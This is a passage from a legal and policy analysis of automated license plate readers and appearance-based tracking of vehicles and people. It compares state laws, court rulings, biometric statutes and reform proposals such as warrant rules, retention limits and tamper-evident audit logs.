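| Sighting | Alabama's registry | California | Washington | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate read | All four | Sharing and audits | All four | All four |
| Roof rack, plate-reader database | No record | Sharing and audits | All four | All four |
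| Roof rack, traffic video | No record | None | None | Arguably all four |
| Green jacket, street video | No record | None | None | None |

California lets most agencies choose their own purposes and retention periods for plate reader data. A 2025 state bill would have required them to delete, within 60 days, anything that did not match a hotlist (California Assembly, 2025). A picture of a car with a covered plate could not match a list of plates, so agencies would have had to delete it too.

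#### The roof rack in the plate-reader database

Washington and Virginia expressly let police search by a vehicle's characteristics, for the same purposes as a search by plate. Connecticut appears not to. Its law lets police compare plate-reader data with certain official databases or enter a plate number, and it forbids other police uses. Searching for a feature such as a roof rack is neither of the permitted uses. Chen describes the same two police uses in the legislature's official summary.

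If courts read the law that way, legislators who added "vehicle descriptors" restricted searches by appearance more than searches by plate. The detective in the Virginia lottery-ticket case, who had only a description of a BMW, could not have run his search in Connecticut without a warrant. Police might reply that comparing descriptions is lawful because some official databases describe stolen cars as well as listing their plates. That argument would help them find a stolen car but not the car of an unknown robber. A Connecticut court may have to decide the question, because people harmed by a violation can sue the agency for a court order.

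States also differ on whether an appearance match justifies a stop. In Virginia, an officer may stop a car after an alert if its plate or its "identifying characteristics" match the database. Washington requires the officer either to check the plate or to have some independent suspicion. Oregon requires someone to confirm the plate number, issuing state and other characteristics before an officer stops a car because of an alert. Virginia's rule is the weakest of the three, because many cars may share a colour and a roof rack. The difference is smaller in practice, since a covered plate is usually itself a reason to stop a car.

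Searches by appearance are also harder to audit. A list of the plates that an officer searches most often can expose stalking. Laws in Virginia, Washington and Oregon require the log to record the search terms, but an officer can look for the same car by searching "red hatchback, ski rack" one day and "small red car" the next, which leaves no plate to count.

#### The roof rack in traffic video

California's and Washington's laws don't cover a traffic camera unless it feeds a system that reads plates. A city could therefore search its traffic video for vehicles by appearance without following these rules, as long as it left plate reading off. If it added plate reading, all the cameras' pictures would come under the rules. A supplier could also keep plate reads in one database and searchable video in another. Washington requires police to get a warrant for privately held plate-reader data,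 but that requirement does not apply to a shop's ordinary video.

Virginia's law probably covers software that recognises vehicles in traffic video, if the camera counts as "high-speed". The law exempts systems that agencies use for traffic enforcement or for anything unrelated to criminal justice. A city could count cars under that exemption, but the exemption would be hard to apply once a detective used the same software to look for a suspect. The law would not cover an officer who watched the recording without the software.

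Connecticut's definition fits this camera best, because it does not require high speed and the device only has to be capable of the task. But the law excludes devices that provide evidence "used in enforcement of an offense". Read literally, the exclusion could cover even a plate reader whose photograph helps convict a robber. A court would probably limit it to devices like the speed, work-zone and school-bus cameras the law lists as examples. Otherwise, another clause that lets courts admit plate-reader data as evidence would make little sense.

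#### The green jacket

None of these laws clearly applies to a pedestrian in ordinary street video, though they do apply if a plate reader happens to photograph him. The data covered by Virginia's law includes "any peripheral images collected from which analytical data may be extracted". Police there may search those images for a man in a green jacket while investigating a crime, but they must record the purpose and delete the images on time.

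Washington and Oregon are stricter about such searches. Washington lets police search by plate or vehicle characteristics, and Oregon lets them identify vehicles linked to crimes. Neither state's law lists searching for a person by clothing as a permitted use. 404 Media found searches such as "person on skateboard" in Flock's records. Such a search would therefore probably be unlawful on a plate reader in either state, but these laws would not forbid it on a street camera beside the plate reader.

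Washington's law also has one clause about tracking people. It excludes video from police body and dashboard cameras from plate-reader data unless someone makes the video searchable by plate, vehicle, individual or another unique identifier in order to track a person or vehicle. Following the person in the green jacket through body-camera video therefore seems to come under the law. The clause does not mention street cameras, which are more useful for following someone across a city.

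### What drivers show to the public

American police have defended plate searches partly by pointing out that the law requires drivers to display plates. The argument comes from *New York v. Class*, a 1986 Supreme Court case about vehicle identification numbers. The Court found it unreasonable to expect privacy in something the law requires to be in plain view. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia used that reasoning in the Norfolk case. The reasoning does not apply to appearance, because no law requires a roof rack, a dented door or a green jacket.

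Police lose little by giving up an argument that applies only to plates, because the Norfolk court also relied on a 1992 Fourth Circuit ruling that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the visible exterior of a car on a public road. That rule covers racks, stickers and dents as easily as plates.

Drivers tracked by appearance also lose an argument they can make against plate readers. Harper objects that the law forces drivers to display an identifier, and the Kansas Justice Institute makes the same point in its suit against Wichita under the Kansas constitution. That objection does not extend to a bumper sticker, which a driver can peel off.

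But another of Harper's arguments does carry over. He writes that the software analyses a car's appearance to produce a signature used only to link one sighting to the next, and that this is a search in the natural sense of the word. The Norfolk plaintiffs also asked for an "ordinary-meaning" test. Judge Davis ruled that precedent didn't allow it, but Kansas judges can interpret their own state's constitution differently.

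Courts have upheld searches that began with a car's appearance. The searches for the Acura in *Martin* and the BMW in *Robinson* each produced a few photographs at most. The 26 photographs in *Sturdivant*, taken over six weeks, come closer to tracking. These rulings give police good authority for finding a car by its appearance, but the courts did not decide how the law treats a long record that software assembles from appearance alone.

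### From 75 places to every camera in the city

In ruling for Norfolk, Davis relied heavily on the fact that the cameras, at 75 places, recorded only two to three full plate matches a day for each plaintiff. The plaintiffs objected that counting only full matches missed some sightings, but they offered no larger count. Davis also limited his ruling to the features Norfolk used and treated anything else Flock sells as irrelevant.

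Adding appearance matching to the same cameras would probably change the count only slightly, since they already read plates very accurately, but connecting other cameras could change it much more. If Norfolk linked 1,500 traffic, school and shop cameras, each in a different place, to software that recognises vehicles, the number of places would rise from 75 to 1,575.

If a plaintiff's car were recorded at each new place as often as at each plate reader, the daily total would rise from 2.5 sightings to about 52, roughly half the rate in *Carpenter*. That estimate is too high, because police put plate readers on the busiest roads. If the car were recorded only a fifth as often at each new place, there would still be about 12 sightings a day. These figures are illustrative and assume that the software recognises the car every time.

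Plate reads would also make the matching more reliable. Each read would confirm where the car was, so the software would need to follow it by appearance only between reads, a gap that averaged 45 to 50 minutes in Norfolk. If the car passed three ordinary cameras in a gap and the software matched it correctly 90 percent of the time at each, it would get all three right about 73 percent of the time. A mistake in one gap would not carry over to the next.

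Davis answered the plaintiffs' jigsaw theory by saying that officers would have to fill most of the gaps themselves. Appearance matching would weaken that answer, because software would fill many of those gaps.

Davis thought a denser network of plate readers might change the result, but a city would have to buy and install those readers. Software could bring a city closer to that density using existing cameras.

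A court would have to decide whether to consider such features before a city uses them. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed in the Norfolk appeal, argues that it should. The brief relies on *Kyllo v. United States*, a 2001 case about a thermal camera aimed at a house. The Supreme Court said in that case that its rule must take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development.

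Davis and other trial judges have refused to rule on what cameras might do later. Their caution is sensible when a feature is only a possibility, but harder to defend when the supplier already sells it and could switch it on through an update. In a 2025 state survey that EPIC cites, 63 percent of the 251 Virginia agencies that replied used plate readers, and 86 percent of those used Flock. An update from Flock could therefore change what roughly 135 Virginia agencies can search.

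### Security cameras, wrong matches and missing names

The best argument against constitutional protection is that courts have deliberately declined to restrict security cameras, as the Supreme Court did in *Carpenter*. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit wrote that people know street cameras may film them. A city that searches its existing video could argue it has added no surveillance.

That argument works well for one camera or a few. If police search an hour of video outside a robbed shop for a green jacket, the software does what an officer could do by watching. The argument works less well for a whole city, because the *Carpenter* exception was for "conventional" tools. In a passage that Davis quoted, Judge Payne wrote that plate readers capture "images of locations, not individuals". Re-identification software instead sorts images from many locations by who or what appears in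 them. The Baltimore planes also took ordinary photographs of public streets, and the court objected because together the images recorded everyone's movements.

Police could also point to matching errors, because in *Porter* the Fifth Circuit counted the plate reader system's failures in their favour. Police learn less from a list of possible matches than from a phone record, and a defendant would struggle to show that a trail of mostly wrong matches revealed the whole of his movements.

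The privacy claim in *Carpenter* succeeded even though some records placed the phone only within four square miles. But police knew whose phone it was, whereas with appearance matching they may be following the wrong person. That mistake still exposes a stranger's movements, though it may not reveal the suspect's. After *Chatrie*, whether police conduct a search does not depend on what they find. Errors therefore justify doubting the evidence more than they justify letting police collect it freely.

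Police can also argue that nobody's name is attached to a grey car or a green jacket. Virginia's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Neal v. Fairfax County Police Department* (McCullough, 2020), when it reversed an order that had stopped the county's police from passively collecting plate data. The state's privacy law applied only to record systems that contain a person's name, number or other identifying details. The police had to consult a separate database to connect a plate with its owner, so the law did not cover the plate database.

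That ruling interpreted a statute. A year later, the Fourth Circuit rejected the same argument under the Fourth Amendment. Images from Baltimore's surveillance planes showed only blurred dots, but the court protected them because police could follow a dot home and work out who it was. Police could identify someone in a green jacket the same way. The comparison is strongest for people on foot, since the planes followed pedestrians too.

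But the planes recorded each dot's path, whereas appearance software has to infer the path and may get it wrong. If it accurately linked sightings across most of a city's cameras, the Baltimore ruling would be a strong precedent for requiring a warrant, but the Norfolk ruling would fit better if the software produced only a few uncertain matches a day.

### Clothing, build and gait in biometric law

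Biometric laws regulate body measurements that can identify people. The best-known American one is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which lets people sue companies that collect such data without written consent. It covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, but not photographs or physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour.

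Under that wording, a green jacket is not biometric data. A person's build is close to the excluded descriptions of height and weight, and gait is not on the protected list. However, software that computes an embedding from a picture of a whole person may use the face along with the clothes, even if its maker does not call it face recognition. A plaintiff suing the maker could argue that this involves a scan of face geometry, but would need evidence of what the network measures.

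The Illinois act would do little to restrict police, because it exempts state and local government and contractors working for them. California's consumer privacy law does name gait patterns that can identify someone, but it regulates businesses rather than police.

City bans on face recognition are often just as narrow. San Francisco, which passed the first in 2019, defines the technology as an automated process that helps identify someone "based on an individual's face". Boston's 2020 ban also refers to the face. Neither definition covers following someone by clothing, build or gait. Oakland later extended its ban to other physical and behavioural characteristics that software can recognise from a distance. That wording probably covers gait and may cover build, but clothing is not a physical or behavioural characteristic of the person wearing it.

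| Law | Clothing | Build | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric act | No | Probably not | Not listed |
| San Francisco and Boston face recognition bans | No | No | No |
| Oakland ban | Probably not | Possibly | Probably |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Yes, if used to establish identity | Yes, if used to establish identity |

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, defines biometric data more broadly, as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The preamble mentions body shape, gait and posture as well as the face.

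Since February 2, 2025, the act has banned police from using biometric data to identify people remotely and in real time in public places. Member states may make exceptions to find missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes.

Clothing probably falls outside the definition because it is not a characteristic of the body. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices say that a related term, biometric categorisation, does not include sorting people by clothes or accessories.

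The ban also applies only to systems that identify people by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Software that compares a suspect's gait with stored recordings of known offenders would meet this condition. It is less clear whether software that follows an unnamed man from camera to camera would meet it, even if it recognizes his gait, because it may compare him only with other recent footage. Police could argue that this tracks him without establishing who he is. A privacy regulator could reply that the recent footage is itself a reference database.

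The act has separate rules for biometric searches of recorded video. Police looking for a particular suspect will generally need approval from a judge or another authority whose decisions a court can review. Those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

European police need a legal basis for tracking someone by clothing, even if they use no biometric data, because video that they can connect with a person is still personal data. They must also limit how long they keep the results. Germany's 2018 plate ruling held that scanning every plate to find one car interferes with every driver's rights. The same reasoning could apply to scanning every pedestrian for a green jacket, though the court would have to weigh how serious that intrusion is.

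### Tracking sold as an alternative to face recognition

The narrow definitions have created a market for software that follows people without using their faces. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the company developed Track to help police identify suspects where they are not allowed to track faces. He said it also helps when a face is hidden or out of view.

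The ACLU objected that such tracking raises many of the same privacy concerns as face recognition. Both sides are partly right. Face recognition can compare a stranger in a video with millions of driving licence photographs and produce a possible name within seconds. Track cannot identify a stranger from a green jacket, and it usually loses the trail when the person changes clothes. It is therefore less dangerous as a way to identify strangers or follow someone for years.

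But police do not always need a face to identify someone. If they follow someone home from a demonstration, the address may be enough. They can also start with a person they already know and use the software to see where he goes that day and whom he meets. A ban on face recognition gives him little protection against this.

Clothing is also less distinctive than a face. Two strangers may wear the same jacket, and thousands of football supporters may wear the same shirt. Veritone can fairly say that a person should check each match before acting on it, and this may prevent a wrongful arrest. But to check the matches, an officer has to look through footage of everyone who resembled the suspect.

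## How could rules cover tracking by any method?

A law can regulate tracking itself, meaning the use of records to find out where a particular car or person has been, instead of regulating the camera. Such a law applies whether the software recognised a plate, a roof rack or a green jacket. It is harder to write because its wording can also cover counting traffic or watching a shop's video. Colorado's legislators tried this approach in 2026 and narrowed the bill to plate readers in committee, but it still did not pass.

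### Regulating the camera or the tracking

Most proposals regulate a device. In July 2026 three House Republicans introduced a bill to stop the federal government from buying Flock cameras or similar technology, according to Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026). The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026), a draft for state legislatures, regulates high-speed cameras whose software reads plates or vehicles. It excludes traffic cameras without plate recognition software, so a city could argue that it doesn't cover software that recognises cars only by appearance.

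Rules for specific devices are easier to apply than rules that cover tracking by any method. A police chief can tell from an equipment list which device rules apply, but whether a tracking rule applies depends on what officers do with the records.

Minnesota combines the two approaches. Police there need a warrant to use plate-reader data to "monitor or track" the subject of an active criminal investigation, according to LAPPA. That law would not require a warrant for the same tracking through ordinary video.

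The Institute for Justice's *The Protecting Everyone from Excessive Police Surveillance (PEEPS) Act* is a model law that would require a warrant for a person's "historical location information". The Colorado General Assembly's version, the *PEEPS Act* (2026), originally covered any public or private database containing photos, videos, plate data, face recognition data or phone location records. Officials would have needed a warrant to see where a person or vehicle had been more than 24 hours earlier. The exceptions included consent, a stolen car whose owner agreed to the search, and emergencies.

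Colorado's amended bill covered only material captured with plate readers and changed the time limit to 72 hours, but it defined plate readers broadly enough to include software that turns vehicle characteristics or occupants into data. The bill passed two committees, 5–2 and 4–3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Ban Government Access Historical Location Information Database* (2026). On April 29 the sponsors gave up, and the Senate postponed debate to July 4, seven weeks after the session was due to end.

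### One definition, several uses

In the earlier example, a driver covers his plate, passes a plate reader and a traffic camera, and walks away in a green jacket. A detective looks for him four days later. Colorado's original definition covers all three searches because it depends on what the records reveal, not on how the software recognised him.

It also covered much more, because "access" included viewing a recording by hand and the rule applied to every government employee. Read literally, it would have stopped a traffic engineer from opening last week's video of a junction to count cars, since the video shows where vehicles were. The exceptions covered tolls, traffic enforcement and parking enforcement but not traffic counts, and an engineer with no crime to investigate could not get a warrant. The Colorado Municipal League, which represents cities and towns, warned in its *Position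 Paper* (2026) that the bill could also cover doorbell video, business security footage and routine case files.

A narrower rule could apply only when someone uses software to find or link sightings of a particular vehicle or person across more than one place or day. The table compares this rule with both versions of the Colorado bill.

| Use, four days after the recording | Colorado, original | Colorado, amended | Rule on linking by software |
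|---|---|---|---|
| Searching plate-reader photos for the roof rack | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Searching city traffic video for the car | Covered | Arguable | Covered |
| Following the green jacket through street video | Covered | No | Covered |
| Watching an hour of one shop's video | Covered | No | No |
| Counting cars at one junction | Covered, read literally | Probably not | No |
| Matching cars between junctions to measure delays | Covered | Arguable | Covered unless exempt |
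| Matching toll-road entries with exits | Exempt | Exempt | Covered unless exempt |

It is unclear whether the amended bill covers traffic video that an ordinary camera recorded and recognition software analyzed later. A court would have to decide whether such video was "captured using" plate-reader technology.

The linking rule does not cover officers who watch footage themselves. This gap is tolerable because the time it takes to watch footage limits how many people police can follow. Harper's objection to Flock's car signatures is also about linking.

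Rules covering any method of tracking would need exemptions for measuring delays and charging tolls. Colorado's exemptions applied only if officials used the information solely for the exempt purpose, so a detective could not have used the toll records. LAPPA's draft requires universities to remove identifying details but lets public transit agencies study travel patterns without doing so. Removing those details would still be weak protection, since someone who knows a few of the places a vehicle has been can pick out its trail in most cases. A safer exemption would let a city match cars between junctions only if it deleted the individual matches within hours and kept only the average times.

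### Approval for new uses of old cameras

Cities can also control tracking by requiring approval of the technology used for it. The ACLU's model ordinance, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), requires a public hearing and a council vote before a city department acquires surveillance technology. Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco have similar laws.

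The model ordinance also requires a council vote before a department uses existing technology "in a manner not previously approved". If a supplier's update let police search traffic cameras by clothing, they could not use the feature until the council had approved it. The department would have to publish a policy on retention, sharing and auditing at least 21 days before the hearing. Anyone could sue over a violation. The city would have to destroy unlawfully collected data, but only after giving a defendant a copy of anything that might help the defence.

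Council approval adapts to new methods better than any definition of a plate reader does, but it sets no minimum protection. A council can allow data to be kept for a year and searched without a warrant. Approval also doesn't guarantee compliance, as the outside searches of San Francisco's plate data showed. The *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act*, a draft from the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, simplifies the ACLU's requirements so that more places will adopt them.

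### Why stored video needs its own limit

Suppose a city deletes plate reads after seven days but keeps traffic video for 60 days to settle crash claims. On day 40, a detective can use software to read plates in the video or look for a car with a roof rack, even if the video wasn't searchable when it was recorded. The city can therefore track cars for 60 days, whatever limit its plate-reader law sets.

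Searching all the video would take a lot of computing, since 1,500 cameras produce 36,000 hours of it a day. But a detective who knows roughly where and when a car was driving may need to search only a few dozen hours.

Deleting all video within a week would be the simplest remedy, but it would destroy evidence that crash victims, people with complaints against police, and defendants may need. Rules could instead let a city keep the video for 60 days but require a warrant to search it for a particular car or person after the first few days.

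Colorado's original bill treated some video in a similar way. It exempted recordings from government buildings, dashboard cameras and body cameras as long as nobody indexed or searched them by a unique identifier to track someone, and no query could reveal where someone had been. The second condition matters because a person could be tracked by a green jacket, which is not a unique identifier. Agencies would have had a strong reason not to make such an archive searchable, because doing so would have ended the exemption and, with it, their right to keep most footage beyond four days.

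The league later objected, in CML's *Position Papers* (2026), that the amended bill would make cities delete traffic enforcement images after 30 days, when drivers may still be disputing their tickets. The bill let agencies keep evidence for a legal proceeding, but only if a supervisor justified it in writing. A fixed exception for unpaid or disputed tickets would solve this with less paperwork.

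A November 2026 audit of Seattle's Real Time Crime Center, where police monitor the city's cameras, recommended that investigators get a warrant to search stored footage (Barnett, 2026, *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*). Rules for city cameras don't cover private ones. The Policing Project's *An Act to Regulate Police Use of Lateral Surveillance* addresses these, because police who rely on a shop's cameras avoid the public scrutiny that usually comes with buying their own.

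### Warrants for older records

The proposals differ in how far back police may look without a judge, and in how much is left for a judge to approve.

| Proposal | Court approval needed after | Ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, original | 24 hours | 4 days |
| Colorado, amended | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Tennessee | 24 hours | 2 to 7 days |
| ACLU plate-reader bill | 48 hours | 48 hours |

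A warrant would have given police at most three more days of records under Colorado's original bill, and 27 more under the amended one. Tennessee's bill, summarised in BillTrack50's *TN HB2608* (2026), provides for warrants only in felony investigations.

A 24-hour threshold leaves same-day tracking unregulated. A detective who searched that evening could follow the driver from the first plate read to the last sighting of his jacket without asking a judge. An officer who searched every evening and took notes could compile a month-long record of movements, unless the rule counted repeated searches together.

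The ACLU's plate-reader bill lets police or a defendant have plate reads preserved before a court decides whether they can see them. They make a sworn request for reads from a particular camera or of a particular plate, and must say that they will ask a court for access within seven days. If they don't apply, or the court refuses, the agency destroys the reads. This answers part of the police objection to short retention periods. Darrell Lowe, the police chief in Redmond, Washington, said that "three days or three hours provides no investigative value", according to Axios' *Washington eyes limits on license plate data* (2026). Under the bill, officers would have to request preservation before the reads are deleted, but could seek access afterwards. This doesn't help when a victim reports a rape or burglary a week later and the reads are already gone.

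Emergency exceptions are essential, since a kidnapped child may be in the car, but they can also become a routine excuse. Colorado's bill would have required a supervisor to record the facts behind each exception, but no judge would have reviewed them. Federal wiretap law offers a stricter model. In some emergencies investigators may start listening at once, but they must apply to a judge within 48 hours.

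Software could also enforce the warrant rule by locking older records until the court issues a one-time code. The code would open only records that match the plate, or the description and area, and the dates named in the warrant. Asking only for a warrant number would not be enough, because an officer could invent one. The system would need a separate emergency override that alerts the court.

### Matching without keeping

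In a match-and-delete system for hotlist alerts, the police server sends the hotlist to the camera, which reads each plate and compares it with the list in its own memory. The camera sends an officer the photograph, place and time of any match, and erases the photograph and text of every other plate without sending them anywhere.

The main drawback is that police lose historical searches. A smaller one is that Flock reads plates in the cloud, so it would have to redesign its cameras or delete the reads on its servers. Outsiders would find server deletion harder to check, whereas an auditor could test a camera by driving past with plates that are not on the list and looking for any trace of them in its network traffic and storage. Someone also has to control the list, because an officer who adds an ex-wife's plate will receive her location each time she passes a camera.

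Match-and-delete works much less well for appearance. The camera would compare embeddings and need a cut-off for how similar two cars must be to count as a match. If it wrongly matched 0.5 percent of other cars, a camera that sees 5,500 vehicles a day would send about 27 false alerts a day for one wanted car. A network of 176 such cameras would send about 4,800. Appearance alerts are therefore practical only for a few cameras and a few hours, or for a very distinctive car. Each false alert would also save a stranger's location, so the rules would have to require deleting it once an officer rejects the match.

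### Logs that reveal tampering

An ordinary audit log is a file that an administrator may be able to edit. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character. The code for each entry depends on the entry and on the code before it:

code(n) = hash(entry n, code(n − 1))

If someone changes entry 50, its code and every later code change too. An administrator could recalculate them all to hide the change, so the system sends the latest code to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor later recalculates the codes from the log and compares them with the ones it received. A mismatch proves that someone altered or removed an entry that the received code covered.

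The method takes very little computation. It protects the evidence an audit needs, but it cannot detect a false reason that an officer typed at the time of the search, or a search that never entered the log, so an audit is still necessary.

The log must also record what officers searched for and what they saw. Colorado's bill required a full description of the location information that officers saw, which Flock's logs lack. But it also required redacting plate numbers from the same record, which would have hidden repeated searches for an ex-partner. Replacing each plate number with the same code every time would protect drivers and still reveal the repetition. For appearance searches, the log should save the picture or description the officer used and the results the officer opened, since a stalker can describe one car in many ways.

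Independent audits cost more than audits by supervisors, but supervisors are checking their own officers. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2025 bill, he said the state had no money for the audits it required, according to News From The States. The next year's bill made the audits depend on future funding. Colorado's bill originally required supervisors to audit the records every 90 days, but the final version made audits optional, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-070* (2026).

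### Checking an appearance match before a stop

In October 2025 the driver of a speeding Dodge Durango killed three people on a Florida motorway and fled. Investigators searching Flock found a black Durango nearby that was registered to Lindsey Isaacs. She spent 13 days in jail before other investigators noticed that her car had no scratches, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges against her and charged another woman.

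LAPPA's draft would not let police stop a car on an alert alone. They would also need independent suspicion or confirmation that the plate "or identifying characteristics" match the list. For an appearance alert, the second option is circular, because an officer who confirms that the car is a black Durango has only repeated the software's match. The rule should require evidence the software did not use, such as the plate, crash damage or a witness's description of the driver. Some suspects' cars would get away during the check, but a quick look for damage would have spared Isaacs nearly two weeks in jail.

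### Warrants, audits or a ban?

Flock Safety opposes warrant requirements, which it says would burden officers, but accepts other state rules. Its policy director, Andrea Korb, said there should not be "unfettered access to all vehicles and all cameras for any reason", according to TechSpot. She expects many state bills in 2027.

Colorado's legislative staff expected the amended bill to add only minimal work for the courts, but that estimate doesn't include officers' time. Suppose each warrant application takes two hours. If police needed a warrant for one in a hundred of San Jose's 261,711 searches, the applications would take about 5,200 hours, or a year's work for two or three officers. If they needed one for every tenth search, the applications would take 26 officers. The burden depends mostly on how many searches reach back far enough to need a warrant, which police could count from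 their logs.

The Colorado Municipal League's best objection is that a warrant is "not possible" when police have only half a plate or a description of a car. That goes too far, because a judge could approve a geofence-style warrant for matching cars in a certain area and period. But the validity of geofence warrants is unsettled, and the University of Colorado Boulder's *Model framework regulating geofence warrants* (2025) would reserve them for the most serious crimes. A similar rule for cars might prevent police from searching for a burglar's car this way. Legislators could meet much of the objection by letting police search without a warrant within a small area and a period of an hour or two around a reported crime, but requiring a warrant to follow any car they find.

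Police chiefs have acknowledged the privacy risk for years. The International Association of Chiefs of Police warned in 2009 that plate readers might discourage social and political activity, according to LAPPA. Its 2024 report said police must weigh any technology's benefits against possible rights violations. That leaves open whether a judge should do the weighing.

The Institute for Justice (2026) accepts that police may use the cameras but wants a warrant for historical searches. Like the Libertas Institute, it argues that supervisor approval and log checks would at most catch some people who misuse the system "after the fact, when the damage has already been done". A warrant rule could prevent the search itself if the system blocked searches that lacked a warrant. Andrew Wheeler, a criminologist who regularly works with police departments and was the Institute for Justice's expert witness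 in the Norfolk case, also favours warrants (Wheeler, 2026).

EFF (2026) goes further and argues that mass collection of drivers' locations should not exist, because no policy or software update can make it safe. Until it ends, EFF wants courts and legislatures to strictly limit it. The ACLU likewise helps communities cancel their contracts while promoting its model bills. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, dismissed several of Flock's new safeguards as "retreads of previous inadequate safety measures" (Marlow).

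The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to limit plate readers rather than ban them. It reports that Florida became the first state to bar them from state highways, in September 2026 (R Street Institute). A ban prevents misuse that a badly enforced warrant rule would not, because the records are never made. But a ban on plate readers still covers only one type of device. If Florida left ordinary traffic cameras on the same highways and police searched their video for vehicles by appearance, drivers would lose part of the ban's protection.
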